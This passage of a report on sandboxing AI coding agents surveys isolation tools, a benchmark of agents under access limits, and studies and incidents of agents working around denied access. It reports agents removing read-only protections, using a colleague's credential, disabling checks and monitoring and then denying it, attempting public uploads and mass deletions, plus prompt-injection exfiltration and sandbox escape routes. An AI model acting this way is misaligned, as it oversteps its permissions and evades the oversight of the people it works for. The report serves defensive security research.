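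claude-sandbox, a small open-source project, keeps the inner layer. It runs Claude Code under bubblewrap inside a dev container, preferably with Podman, an alternative to Docker, running without administrator rights. It also blocks the agent from the editor's connections to the container, which could otherwise lead back to the host. By default, it blocks internal networks but leaves the internet open, so it protects a company's other machines better than it protects the source code.

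### Local products that use virtual machines

Docker Sandboxes is a free product that runs Claude Code in a microVM on the user's machine and synchronises the project with the microVM. The microVM has its own Docker service, so the agent can start containers without using the host's. workmux lets users choose between containers and virtual machines made with Lima, a tool that runs Linux on a local computer.

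Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, also uses a local virtual machine. Its users may not understand shell commands well enough to judge approval prompts, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their judgment. The virtual machine can access only the folders mounted in it, and the user's credentials stay in the host's protected store. Users can mount a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete.

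In the first version of Cowork, the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine. No process outside could grant an exception, so neither a tired user nor a prompt injection could get a command to run on the host. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and the agent couldn't help fix it. Anthropic later moved the loop outside the virtual machine and kept code execution inside.

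Anthropic says this change had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits which files and network the agent's code can reach. It does require more trust in the program outside, which now has to send every command to the right place. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers back to the host, partly because some of them need to reach databases or other programs there. Those servers are now trusted software outside the boundary, as they are with Claude Code's built-in sandbox.

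OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a similar division for agents that companies build. OpenAI runs the harness, while a small program in the customer's container or other environment runs commands, handles files and uses local MCP servers.

Isolation can also hide the agent from a company's security team. Monitoring software on the host detects Cowork's virtual machine as a single process and can't inspect the programs inside. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

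### What the boundary costs the user

Anthropic rates the setup effort for its built-in sandbox as minimal on macOS and low on Linux, compared with medium for a dev container and high for a virtual machine. Its cloud sessions need no such setup, but they require a Claude subscription and, for a GitHub repository, a connected account.

A container or virtual machine needs its own copies of the developer's tools, dependencies and settings. A Claude cloud session starts from what is in the repository, so it lacks the developer's personal instructions and locally installed MCP servers. A setup script can install missing tools, and Anthropic saves the result for about a week. If the script takes longer than about five minutes, Anthropic doesn't save the result, and the next session has to run the script again.

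Some work is unsuited to cloud machines. Claude's run Ubuntu with about 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk, which may be too little for a large build. The GitHub proxy blocks some common commands, including those `gh` uses for pull requests, and in July cloud sessions couldn't complete browser-based logins to Amazon's cloud. If a company allows connections to Anthropic's service only from its own network addresses, all its cloud sessions fail. Building an iPhone app requires macOS, and testing with a device on the developer's desk has to be done from the developer's own computer.

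Developers who run into these limits can go back to running the agent directly on their own computers. The built-in sandbox is the only form of isolation that Claude Code can enforce through its own settings. Working in a shared dev container is only a convention unless the company uses device management to stop people from running Claude Code outside it.

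## How agents perform and behave when access is denied

An agent that can't install a package or write to a directory may find a permitted way to finish the task, break a rule to finish it, or fail. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measures how many tasks fail under such limits and how much more the rest cost. Evidence on rule-breaking comes from staged tests and incidents that companies have made public.

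### The tasks and the limits

The researchers, who work at Accomplish AI, used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out in a terminal, such as building a C compiler or recovering lost work from a Git repository. Twelve models attempted every task three times at each of three levels of restriction, for a total of 9,612 runs. OpenAI's models ran in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code, Grok 4.5 in xAI's Grok Build, and the others in a general-purpose harness called Terminus-2.

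With no limits, the agent had administrator rights on the machine, could write anywhere and could connect to any site. The middle level removed only the administrator rights. The strict level also limited file and network access and removed the remaining ways to gain extra rights. Davidovich and colleagues call it "NIST-derived high" because it draws on a US government catalogue of security controls.

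At the strict level, all traffic went through a proxy that allowed 205 domains, plus the address of the harness's vendor. The researchers adapted this list from the default one for Claude Code on the web, so it covers the same broad mix of code hosts, package servers and cloud providers. They didn't add domains to suit the tasks. The official solutions to 36 tasks need the network. Together they use 30 domains, and 21 of those weren't on the list, including Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets.

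The agent could write to the task's working directories, temporary directories and the harness's own files. The rest of the home directory was read-only, and so were `/usr`, `/bin`, `/sbin`, `/lib`, `/lib64`, `/etc`, `/opt`, `/boot`, `/srv`, `/root`, `/var` and `/home`. The policy didn't restrict reading, so it didn't keep secrets from the agent.

Before each run, automated checks attempted forbidden operations directly and indirectly, such as through child processes. They also confirmed that permitted operations still worked. If a check failed, the researchers discarded that environment and started a new one, so that a faulty setup couldn't count as an agent's failure.

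Nobody told the agents about the policy. A blocked site returned a standard web refusal, and a write to a protected directory returned a read-only error, much like the errors on a badly configured machine. The agents also had no user to ask for an exception. Cursor reports which limit caused a failure, and Codex can request a retry outside the sandbox, so agents in either tool may well do better.

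### Success and cost at each level

| Model | Success with no limits | Success without administrator rights | Success at the strict level | Extra cost at the strict level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | 35% |
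| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | 21% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 167% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | 47% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | 36% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | 34% |

Every model solved fewer tasks and cost more to run at the strict level. The average of the twelve success rates fell from 73.7% with no limits to 61.4% without administrator rights and 59.4% at the strict level. Most of the loss came from removing administrator rights, which many tasks assume the agent has.

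A coding agent on a developer's own computer normally runs as an ordinary user anyway, so the extra loss from file and network limits is a better measure of how much a sandbox reduces its performance. That loss averaged only about two percentage points here, but it could be larger under Codex's defaults, which give commands no network access.

Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 points, but its cost rose by far the most. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its cost rose by 21%. With three attempts per task, small differences between models could easily be due to chance. The results in the Fable 5 row also come partly from Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safety filters passed 29.9% of Fable 5's requests to that model.

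The harness also affects these results. At the strict level, Grok 4.5's success fell by 13.9 points in Codex and 7.1 points in Grok Build. A company choosing an agent for a restricted environment would need to test the model and harness together.

### What separated the runs that adapted

Davidovich and colleagues checked which tasks an agent could still complete under the strict policy. The official solutions to 50 tasks worked unchanged. For another 32, the official solution failed, but the researchers wrote one that obeyed the limits. The remaining seven had no permitted solution because six require writing to a protected directory and the seventh needs a file that only Hugging Face provides.

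On the 82 tasks that remained possible, average success fell from 72.5% with no limits to 65.1% at the strict level. About 84% of the additional failures were on the 32 tasks whose usual solution no longer worked, where success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the other 50, it fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. A team could predict trouble by running its normal build and tests inside the sandbox before giving the agent any work. If they run unchanged, the sandbox probably won't hinder the agent much.

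Agents rarely gave up early. On the 82 possible tasks, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. Most of the extra timeouts came from models in Terminus-2. Models in Codex usually finished in time but with a wrong solution.

The agents that adapted dropped the blocked method and looked for a permitted one. They installed tools in the workspace instead of the system directories, or found the same package on an allowed server. But a tool installed in the workspace can still cause a failure if other programs can't find it.

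One task asks the agent to build the database program SQLite and make it available to other programs. Most agents built it in the workspace, but the official checker looked only where an administrator would have installed it, so it failed all 36 runs at the strict level. After the researchers corrected the checker, 80.6% of those runs passed. The main results use the original checkers, so they slightly overstate how much access restrictions reduce performance.

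A statistics task had the same problem, but there the agents were at fault. They installed the software and nearly always calculated the right averages, but only their own script could find the packages. Every run failed because the checker opened a new session, where the packages could not be found. A colleague rerunning the analysis would have had the same trouble.

Workarounds also cost money when they succeed. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks at the strict level and read all 200 transcripts. On the C compiler task, its success rate stayed at 84%, but the median cost was 2.9 times as high as with no limits. On the task of training an image classifier, its success rate fell from 90% to 29% and the median cost tripled. Almost all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building tools from source code or finding substitute data.

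### Denied operations and what a pass leaves out

At the strict level, 675 of the 2,051 runs with complete records, about a third, had at least one operation denied. Network access was denied in 500 runs, administrator operations in 283, and file writes in 158.

Runs with at least one network refusal averaged 10.5 refusals, and one run had 171. The researchers estimated that 62% of network refusals came from repeated attempts to reach a destination the proxy had already blocked. Some of these attempts were probably not the agent's, since package managers often retry failed downloads automatically. The researchers found no repeated attempts after read-only or permission errors. Unlike a read-only error, a refused connection can look like a temporary fault.

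Davidovich and colleagues don't report what share of runs broke the policy. A denied operation is an attempt that the operating system blocked, often when the agent couldn't have known the rule. In the paper's subtitle, "policy-graded" refers to the increasing levels of restriction. Each run's score depends only on whether the finished task passes the checker.

Grading an agent against a policy requires examining its steps as well as the outcome. If the policy forbids using other people's credentials, an agent that completes a deployment with a colleague's password fails, though it would pass if the grader checked only the finished deployment. An agent that stops and asks for access may fail the task but still follow the policy.

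The impossible Hugging Face task shows another limit of grading only the result. The agent must download a dataset and count its tokens. At the strict level, the agent couldn't reach the dataset, but 13 runs still passed because the checker tested only whether the submitted number was right. The models may have memorised the answer from their training data.

### When the agent can remove the obstacle

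In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) graded the agents' steps. They took 100 real Claude Code sessions from a public dataset and cut each one off partway. A tested model then continued the work, while a second model wrote the user's messages and the tool results, so no commands ran on a real machine. The tested models were DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3.

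In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file but got a read-only error. Depending on the model, the agent removed the protection or made the change another way in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. One GPT-5.6 Terra run removed two protections from the file, described each step as a routine repair, and never restored them. A Kimi K3 run tried six approaches.

Without further instructions, a read-only error is ambiguous, because the file's permissions may be wrong and many users would then want them fixed. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the test with a written project rule, presented as a CLAUDE.md file would be, that prohibited editing read-only files or changing their permissions. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra then stopped working around the error, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 sessions. A clear rule evidently helps a lot, but not enough to replace an enforced limit.

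The agents in the Terminal-Bench runs were just as persistent, but they couldn't remove the limits from inside, so they built their tools in the workspace. In Lim and Neo's scenario, the file was protected by a read-only setting, which a process with the user's rights can usually change. Such a setting therefore offers little protection from an agent that runs as the file's owner.

In another scenario, the service rejected the agent's own credential, and a colleague's valid credential was in a nearby file. Across models, the agent used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, with DeepSeek V4 Pro the most frequent. In one session, DeepSeek switched to the colleague's account to open a pull request. When the simulated user objected and asked if the agent could close it, the agent did so from the colleague's account again. The true rate may be higher than 6%, because in some sessions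 the agent never came across the credential.

The same DeepSeek model simulated the user and judged the results, which might have affected the comparison between models. A person who checked a sample of its verdicts agreed with every one from these two scenarios that could be decided.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) also found that agents rarely tried to cross a boundary. It tested three coding agents as their makers ship them, with approval prompts turned off, on small projects where they could find forbidden alternatives. In one set of tasks, a service refused a request, and the project's documentation described an older route marked "do not use". A filter in front of the service blocked forbidden requests.

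With the filter in place, the agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps. All five attempts came from the open-source coding agent OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, and the filter blocked every one. In a separate group of runs without the filter, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45.

These rates are far below the 87 to 94% in Lim and Neo's read-only scenario, probably in part because the forbidden route came with an explicit warning, at least in that set of tasks. The agents and models also differed. Dhuri ran each combination only once, which is not enough to tell whether a general instruction file changed the agents' behaviour at the boundaries.

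### Incidents inside Anthropic

Anthropic has published accounts of several incidents from its staff's use of Claude Code, some from its internal log and some that auto mode stopped. The table covers whether limits on file and network access would have been enough to stop them.

| What the agent did | Would a file and network sandbox have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| Searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens after an authentication error | Not with Claude Code's defaults, which let commands read most files and inherit the environment; hiding or masking the tokens would have kept them from the agent's commands |
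| Tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed | Yes, unless the site was on the list of allowed hosts |
| Tried to share a debugging script through GitHub's public snippet service | Yes, unless the user had allowed that service |
| Retried a failed deployment with its preliminary check turned off | No, if the agent could reach the deployment system |
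| Tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a Kubernetes cluster runs programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs | No, if the agent could reach the cluster |
| Chose a cloud role with full administrative control when the user had asked for read-only billing access | No, if the agent could reach the cloud provider |

As far as Anthropic's descriptions show, the last two incidents didn't follow a refusal. They were overeager actions or honest mistakes, but a sandbox has the same difficulty preventing them. The user's task needs a connection to the cluster or cloud provider, and a network limit that allows the connection allows disastrous changes as well as small ones. Blocking the connection would prevent the harm but also stop the task. An account with fewer permissions on the remote system would be better protection, since it limits what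 the agent can do after it connects.

The two attempts to share material publicly are the strongest examples in favor of limiting network access, but only if the list of allowed hosts is short. The strict Terminal-Bench policy allows 205 domains, including GitHub's snippet service, so it wouldn't have blocked a connection to that service.

Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped the public upload, the mass process kill and the cloud role before they ran, and that in each case Claude then found a safer way to continue or asked the user. Unlike a sandbox, an automatic reviewer can compare an action with the user's request, but the reviewer misses some dangerous actions. Anthropic chose these three examples to show the reviewer working, so they are weak evidence of how agents usually respond to a refusal.

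OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one agent then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### How often agents seek another route

The published incidents show that agents sometimes look for another way when access is denied during real work, but they don't show how often this happens. The 52 real overeager actions in Anthropic's March tests don't give a rate either, because Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions they came from, and other such actions may have gone unnoticed.

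Refusals seem fairly common in ordinary use. Anthropic reported in August that auto mode had refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May. That figure doesn't measure whether the agent then accepted the refusal, and some of the refused actions may have been harmless.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, comes closer to measuring how often agents misbehave in real work. Transluce used a model to grade about 8,600 coding sessions. Transluce found severe cases of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of the public sessions, but in 0.0% of 3,671 of its own sessions. The difference could come from the models, the users or the kind of work.

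The public sessions came from the same dataset that Lim and Neo used, so a rate near 2% and one near 90% can both describe agents continuing similar work. Transluce counted a different and more serious behaviour across whole sessions, most of which may never have presented a similar obstacle, whereas Lim and Neo deliberately created the obstacle in every session.

Estimating how often agents try to get around a refusal in ordinary work requires counting refusals in real sessions and recording what the agent did after each one. None of these sources does that. A company could do so for its own staff's sessions by turning on Codex's optional logs.

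## Which routes each control closes

When a control blocks one route, an agent may find another. The table compares five controls on seven routes to harm, based on how Claude Code, Codex and Cursor normally implement them.

| Route | Permission rules | Human approval | Automatic review | Sandbox around commands | Container or virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect execution through a script | No | Only if the user reads the script | Sometimes | The script runs, within the limits | The script runs, within the limits |
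| Reading private files | The agent's file tools and recognised commands only | Rarely | Rarely | Only files the user has listed | Yes, unless someone mounts them |
| Writing outside the project | Only operations they name | If the prompt shows it | Often | Yes | Yes, except in mounted folders |
| Contacting an unapproved host | Mainly the agent's web tool | If the prompt shows it | Often | Yes | Only with a firewall or proxy |
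| Harm inside the project | Only operations they name | If the prompt shows it | Some commands in Claude Code, almost none in Codex | No, except for protected paths | No |
| Misuse of a valid credential on an approved host | Only operations they name | If the user understands the effect | Sometimes | No | No |
| Tools other than the shell | Yes in Claude Code, but Codex's prefix rules cover only commands | If the call causes a prompt | Sometimes | Mostly no | Yes, for tools that run inside |

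### Why the entries differ

Permission rules and approval prompts cover the command that starts a script, not the script's contents. Cursor's automatic reviewer can open a script before deciding, while Claude Code's has the text only if the agent wrote the script during the session. Codex's reviewer can also look up information, but it never receives scripts that run inside the sandbox.

Approval and review do least to prevent reading, because Claude Code and Codex allow most reads without either. A container protects private files better than the default command sandboxes do, because the files aren't in the container unless someone adds them.

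A sandbox is most useful against writes outside the project and connections to unknown hosts. NVIDIA considers it mandatory to limit both and to block changes to the agent's configuration files. Containers limit writes similarly, but an ordinary container can usually reach the whole internet, so it needs a separate network filter. Automatic reviewers also catch many of these actions if the actions are visible in the command or in a script available to the reviewer.

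None of the five controls reliably prevents damage inside the project, because the agent has to change project files to do its work. Being able to undo the damage therefore matters more. OpenAI recommends giving the agent a separate branch with no uncommitted changes, and committing often. Because the Codex sandbox protects `.git`, committed work should survive a bad command.

Remote systems present a similar problem, because once the user has allowed a host and supplied a credential, a network limit can't distinguish creating a branch from deleting one. A command rule can tell them apart, and so can a person if the prompt makes the effect clear. Anthropic instructs its reviewer to treat anything the agent chose for itself, including the use of a credential it happened to find, as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In tests, though, the reviewer sometimes accepted weak evidence of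 consent. Codex might not consult its reviewer if the sandbox already allows the host.

The products differ in how they control tools other than the shell. Claude Code's permission rules cover all of them, but its sandbox doesn't. According to OpenAI, the Codex sandbox covers built-in file operations as well as commands. Codex also requires approval for any external tool call labelled destructive, even if the call is also labelled read-only. This handles conflicting labels cautiously, but it relies on the tool's developer to label calls correctly.

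Some agents can also control the user's screen. Claude Code does this on the real desktop, outside the sandbox, and prompts the user for each application. Codex sends its application prompts to the user even when Auto-review is on.

An agent can also delegate work to a second agent. In Claude Code, the second agent's commands run under the same sandbox settings, but its reviewer could mistake the first agent's instructions for a request from the user. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the agent hands it over, and checks the second agent's actions again at the end. If the final check finds a problem, it only adds a warning, and the actions have already run by then.

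### One protected source file

*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* makes a similar comparison for a single protected file. Its author uses Claude Code to work on a program that simulates fluid flow. Some of the source files contain unpublished models of materials and reactions, or models licensed under terms that forbid passing on the algorithms. The compiler has to read these files to build the program, but the agent must not read them because anything it reads goes into a transcript that leaves the machine.

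The study lists fifteen ways the file's contents could reach the agent. For each one, it classifies the effect of a container, permission rules, Claude Code's sandbox, and a written instruction to the agent.

| What covers the route | Number of routes | Kinds of route |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules and the sandbox | 2 | A listed command opens the file by its usual path |
| The sandbox only | 7 | The read doesn't match a listed command and path, for example because it goes through an interpreter or a link |
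| Permission rules only | 1 | The agent uses its built-in file reader |
| Neither | 5 | A build step, the compiler's own output, version history, an MCP server or a hook |

The container closes none of the fifteen routes, because the file is in the project mounted inside it. A container protects private files only if they can be left out, and this one can't be. The written instruction is the only measure that can express the whole rule, which is that the compiler may read the file and the agent may not, but nothing enforces the instruction.

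Permission rules miss the seven routes in the second row. The command might contain no program name for a rule to match, leave out the protected path, or name a program that isn't on the list. The sandbox covers these routes because it checks the path when a program opens the file.

Of the five uncovered routes, the hook and the MCP server run outside the sandbox. The build step and the compiler's output are open because the build has to read the file. In this configuration, the sandbox can permit that only by exempting the build's commands by name, and the exemption applies regardless of what those commands do with the file. The author considers the compiler's output the most important of the five routes.

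Version history remains open because the repository also stores the file's contents there, and no rule names that location. Protecting a path therefore doesn't protect every copy of the file. A team could presumably close this route by keeping the protected files in a separate repository that the agent can't open, but that wouldn't close the route through the compiler.

One author made the classification, and no second person checked it. It has 60 entries, one for each combination of the fifteen routes and four measures. Thirty follow directly from the set-up, since the container covers no routes and the instruction enforces nothing. Nine come from the project's rules or Anthropic's documentation, and the remaining 21 rest on the author's reasoning. The author saw Claude Code refuse two of the routes on a decoy copy and didn't try the other thirteen. The counts therefore show what each measure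 can cover in one configuration, but they don't measure how often an attempt would succeed.

The history of the project's deny list shows how hard it is to cover even ordinary commands. Over five weeks, four revisions expanded it from 14 rules to 586, and from 10 command names to 145. The revisions added 118, 13, 4 and finally no new names, but the last one still had to add 30 rules because fifteen commands already on the list had been blocked for a protected directory but not for a single protected file. There was no check that the two sets of rules agreed. The author now generates the rules from one inventory of protected targets.

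The rules rarely affected work on the protected files themselves. Of the 64 refusals in the author's records, the study attributes only four to a protected target. Another 28 came from limits on where the agent could work, and 26 from rules against destructive commands. The count of four is a minimum, because the author assigned a refusal to that category only if no other fitted. A project that edits its protected files every day would probably have more refusals of this kind.

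### What each kind of control can judge

The operating system treats the compiler's read and the agent's read the same way. Both happen under the same user account, and the compiler is a child process of the agent's shell. Afterwards, the compiler turns the text into machine code, while the agent sends it to a model. A sandbox can restrict access to the file whatever command is run, but it has no information about why a program is opening it.

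Security researchers use the term "purpose-based access control" for rules that depend on the reason for a request. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* draws on a 2008 paper by Ji-Won Byun and Ninghui Li, who describe three ways a system can learn that reason. The system can ask whoever makes the request, register a program in advance for a fixed purpose, or infer the purpose.

The written instruction corresponds to the first approach, because it relies on the agent to respect the purpose. Exempting the build corresponds to the second, and it fails because one build can read a file for several purposes. An automatic reviewer attempts the third by comparing an action with the user's request. Byun and Li considered it difficult to infer purpose accurately, and the reviewer errors described earlier suggest that it still is, especially when the user's request is vague.

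More precise enforcement in the operating system would help only partly. ActPlane, a research system from 2026 that the study examines, can apply a rule to every process descended from the agent. The compiler is one of those processes, so a rule that protects the file from the agent also breaks the build. An exception for the compiler lets the build run, but the agent can then run the compiler and read its output.

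An ordinary user can get closer to the intended rule by moving the protected files to a second user account. The agent can request a build of its code through that account, but it can't change the build steps, and it receives only a filtered reply. A reply of only "passed" or "failed" doesn't show the agent what it needs to fix, but the compiler's error messages may quote lines from the protected files. In the author's own project, the agent receives the error messages despite that leak.

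Rules and reviewers, by contrast, can judge a particular push or deletion, but they decide before the command starts, so they can't check the programs it then starts.

NVIDIA argues that operating-system limits should make blocks on individual commands redundant, except as a backup for a misconfigured sandbox. That seems reasonable for attacks that depend on reaching forbidden files or hosts, but less so for an agent that deletes the wrong branch on a host the user has allowed. NVIDIA's guidance doesn't address the risks of inaccurate output, which probably include many mistakes like this.

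Claude Code users can have both kinds of control by turning on the sandbox in auto mode and making sure auto-allow is off. The reviewer then assesses most commands before they run, and the sandbox limits what they can reach. Codex with Auto-review also combines the two, but it does not review harm done inside the sandbox.

### When an allow rule lifts the sandbox

Combining permission rules with a sandbox is less useful if a decision in one turns off the other. An allow rule lets a command start without a prompt, and in both Claude Code and Codex it can also let the command run outside the sandbox.

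In Codex, a command that matches an `allow` rule leaves the sandbox from its first run, because OpenAI defined `allow` that way. The command also skips Auto-review, which handles only requests that would otherwise wait for a person. A single rule can therefore remove the sandbox, the prompt and the reviewer. OpenAI warns in its Auto-review documentation that broad rules "often erase the very boundary Auto-review is meant to guard".

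In Claude Code, an allow rule lets a command run outside the sandbox only by approving an unsandboxed retry, so commands that succeed the first time stay sandboxed. But a command may fail because the sandbox blocked something dangerous, as in the credential-stealing test described earlier, and the rule can then approve running it again without the sandbox.

Users may not expect either behaviour. Someone who allows a project's test command probably wants to stop answering prompts about tests, and may not have considered whether the tests need access to the whole computer. Trębacz and colleagues report finding a configuration file at OpenAI that always allowed a command for starting another Codex session in bypass mode, so the agent could at any time start a session with no sandbox or prompts.

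*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested the Codex read-only sandbox in 83 cases where no allow rule lifted it and recorded no lasting file changes.

OpenAI advises Codex users to keep more commands inside the sandbox by adding narrow writable folders for routine work and adjusting the sandbox's boundary when too many ordinary actions need review. It also recommends precise rules, such as one for the command that runs a Rust project's tests, over a rule for every Python command. The narrower rule is better, but it still lets test code run outside the sandbox, including tests the agent has just written. For such commands, a rule that requires a prompt each time is safer than one that allows them.

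NVIDIA goes further and advises users never to save approvals for actions that cross an isolation boundary. A saved approval can later cover a hostile action that resembles the original. But asking every time would bring back approval fatigue if the agent crosses the boundary often, so the advice suits a sandbox that already allows the project's everyday work.

### What eleven coding agents rely on

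Barbaste and colleagues examined the controls in eleven systems using source code from July 2026. For Claude Code, they used a circulating copy of the source. OpenClaw connects agents to messaging channels and doesn't edit code itself, so they included it for contrast.

| System | Main checks before an action | Limits on running commands |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | Rules, hooks, prompts and an automatic reviewer | Sandbox on macOS, Linux and Windows |
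| Gemini CLI (Google) | Four approval modes | Sandbox on macOS, Linux and Windows, with containers as an option on Linux |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Rules, prompts and an automatic reviewer | Optional sandbox |
| OpenHands | Risk ratings from models and fixed patterns | Containers or remote environments |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Optional confirmation | Optional container or bubblewrap |
| Hermes (Nous Research) | Lists of dangerous commands, scans for planted text and an optional automatic reviewer | None for local commands; optional containers or remote environments |
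| OpenCode | Rules | None |
| Mistral Vibe (Mistral) | Rules and prompts | None |
| Aider | Optional confirmation | None |
| Pi | A check on whether the user trusts the project's configuration | None built in; available through extensions |
| OpenClaw | User roles and approval for some actions | None |

Only Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code include a sandbox as a main part of the product, and Claude Code's is optional. Five of the eleven agents have no built-in isolation. For users of those five, each "yes" in the sandbox column of the first table applies only if they set up isolation themselves.

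The July edition of the study found that a system's size doesn't explain whether it has a sandbox. Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code and OpenCode about 578,000, yet neither includes an operating-system sandbox. In an earlier edition, the two largest systems were also the only two with their own sandboxes on several operating systems. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that sandboxing is a design choice, though it takes thousands of lines of code.

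OpenCode parses each command, checks whether it names files outside the project, and limits an "always allow" choice to a particular kind of command, such as `git commit`. By default, though, it allows almost everything inside the project, and its rules, like most such rules, don't control what other programs do once a permitted command starts them.

OpenHands uses the agent's own model to rate the risk of each action. A model that misunderstands the task may misjudge the risk for the same reason. OpenHands can combine this rating with others, including checks for fixed dangerous patterns, and use the most severe result. If a check fails to run, OpenHands treats the action as high-risk.

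Pi's developers left out a sandbox on purpose. They argue in the documentation that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". The sandbox silently fails to start for some Claude Code users, which gives that argument some support. But a partial sandbox can still stop a script from contacting an unknown host, and Pi's built-in tools run with all the user's permissions unless the user adds an extension.

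Hermes adjusts its checks to how isolated a command is. On the user's own machine, it refuses a short list of catastrophic operations, such as wiping a disk, even in bypass mode. In a container, it skips its checks for dangerous commands because the container limits the damage. Mounting a host directory in the container weakens that isolation, so Hermes turns those checks back on. By contrast, an allow rule in Codex removes the prompt and the reviewer for commands that no longer run in a sandbox.

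## Escapes that remain

Even when a sandbox is on and no allow rule, excluded command or unsandboxed retry has lifted it, a command can still do harm outside it. The command can send data through a host the user has approved, act through a service with greater privileges than its own, or write a file that a trusted program later runs outside the sandbox. A bug in how the product computes the sandbox's limits can leave them wider than the user intended, and a kernel flaw can let a program bypass them.

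Some of these weaknesses are bugs that an update removes, but others are part of the design and remain after updating. In *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, Plaskett (2026) examined Claude Code, Cursor and Codex and found it hard to tell which attacks a vendor would fix and which it would consider the user's responsibility. Flaws in one agent often appeared in another because the vendors had made similar design choices. A security notice about one product is therefore a good reason to check the others.

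### Data sent through an approved host

A list of allowed hosts controls which services a command can contact, but not whose account it uses there. If a script can read a private file and connect to a large code host or cloud storage provider, it may be able to upload the contents to a stranger's account without breaking any limit the operating system enforces.

In May 2026, Anthropic described an incident in which planted instructions led Claude Cowork to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the session's own token.

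Anthropic used to think of the list of allowed hosts as a filter on destinations. It now describes each entry as a grant of capability, because allowing a host allows every function that a command can reach there. This seems the better description. Allowing GitHub, for example, is a risk even if the user trusts the company, because GitHub accepts uploads from anyone with an account.

The main defence is to start with no network access or an empty list of allowed hosts, as Codex and Claude Code do. Claude Code's sandbox also blocks all traffic that doesn't use TCP, the protocol behind most web connections, which closes some less obvious channels. If an entry in its list names a host without a port, commands can use every port on that host, so adding the port number narrows the exception.

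Anthropic could fix the Cowork problem because it runs both the agent and the service. On Anthropic's servers, the attacker's request looked like one from an ordinary customer, but the new proxy runs inside the virtual machine, where it can distinguish the session's token from any other. The general weakness remains, because a user who allows another company's service has no such check unless someone builds one.

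This kind of theft is also hard to detect afterwards. Anthropic points out that the log shows only a successful, authorised request, so it prefers to inspect material before the agent reads it. That inspection can miss things, and it doesn't help when the harmful instruction comes from the user.

In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included an instruction to send out cloud credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The employee had entered the instruction, so defences that compare an action with the user's request had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would reliably stop such an attack. A network allowlist would have blocked this transfer if the destination wasn't on it, but it might not block a transfer to an approved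 host.

### A local service with greater rights

A sandboxed command may be able to bypass its restrictions by sending requests to a service outside the sandbox, such as Docker or a debugger. Programs on the same machine usually communicate through local network ports or Unix sockets, so a sandbox has to control both. According to Anthropic, Windows Subsystem for Linux 2 starts Windows programs through a Unix socket, which Claude Code's sandbox can block only if the user has installed the optional seccomp filter. Without the filter, a sandboxed Linux command may be able to start a Windows program outside the sandbox.

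The proxies in Codex and Claude Code already refuse many local addresses. Codex's proxy also starts with an empty list of permitted Unix sockets, and it blocks a host if it can't look up its address.

Claude Code doesn't apply its local-address check when a company's own proxy looks up the hostname. The check also covers only hostnames, so if the user allows a local IP address without specifying a port, commands can reach every service listening at that address.

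Codex checks a hostname's address before it allows a connection, but the address could change between the check and the connection. OpenAI says that preventing this completely would require connecting to the exact address Codex checked. It recommends additional network controls for anyone who has to assume that an attacker controls the DNS records.

An agent can also escape through a flaw in a service that the sandbox allows it to contact. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models in an internal security test had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a package server, which OpenAI then reported to the server's vendor. The test used research models with reduced safeguards, so it isn't evidence of how often Codex does this in ordinary work. But package servers are a common exception to network restrictions, and many companies let their build machines contact one.

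Fixing the flaw closes one escape route, but the package server still needs internet access to fetch packages for machines that have none. Any service like this has permissions that its clients lack, and its own code must prevent clients from misusing them.

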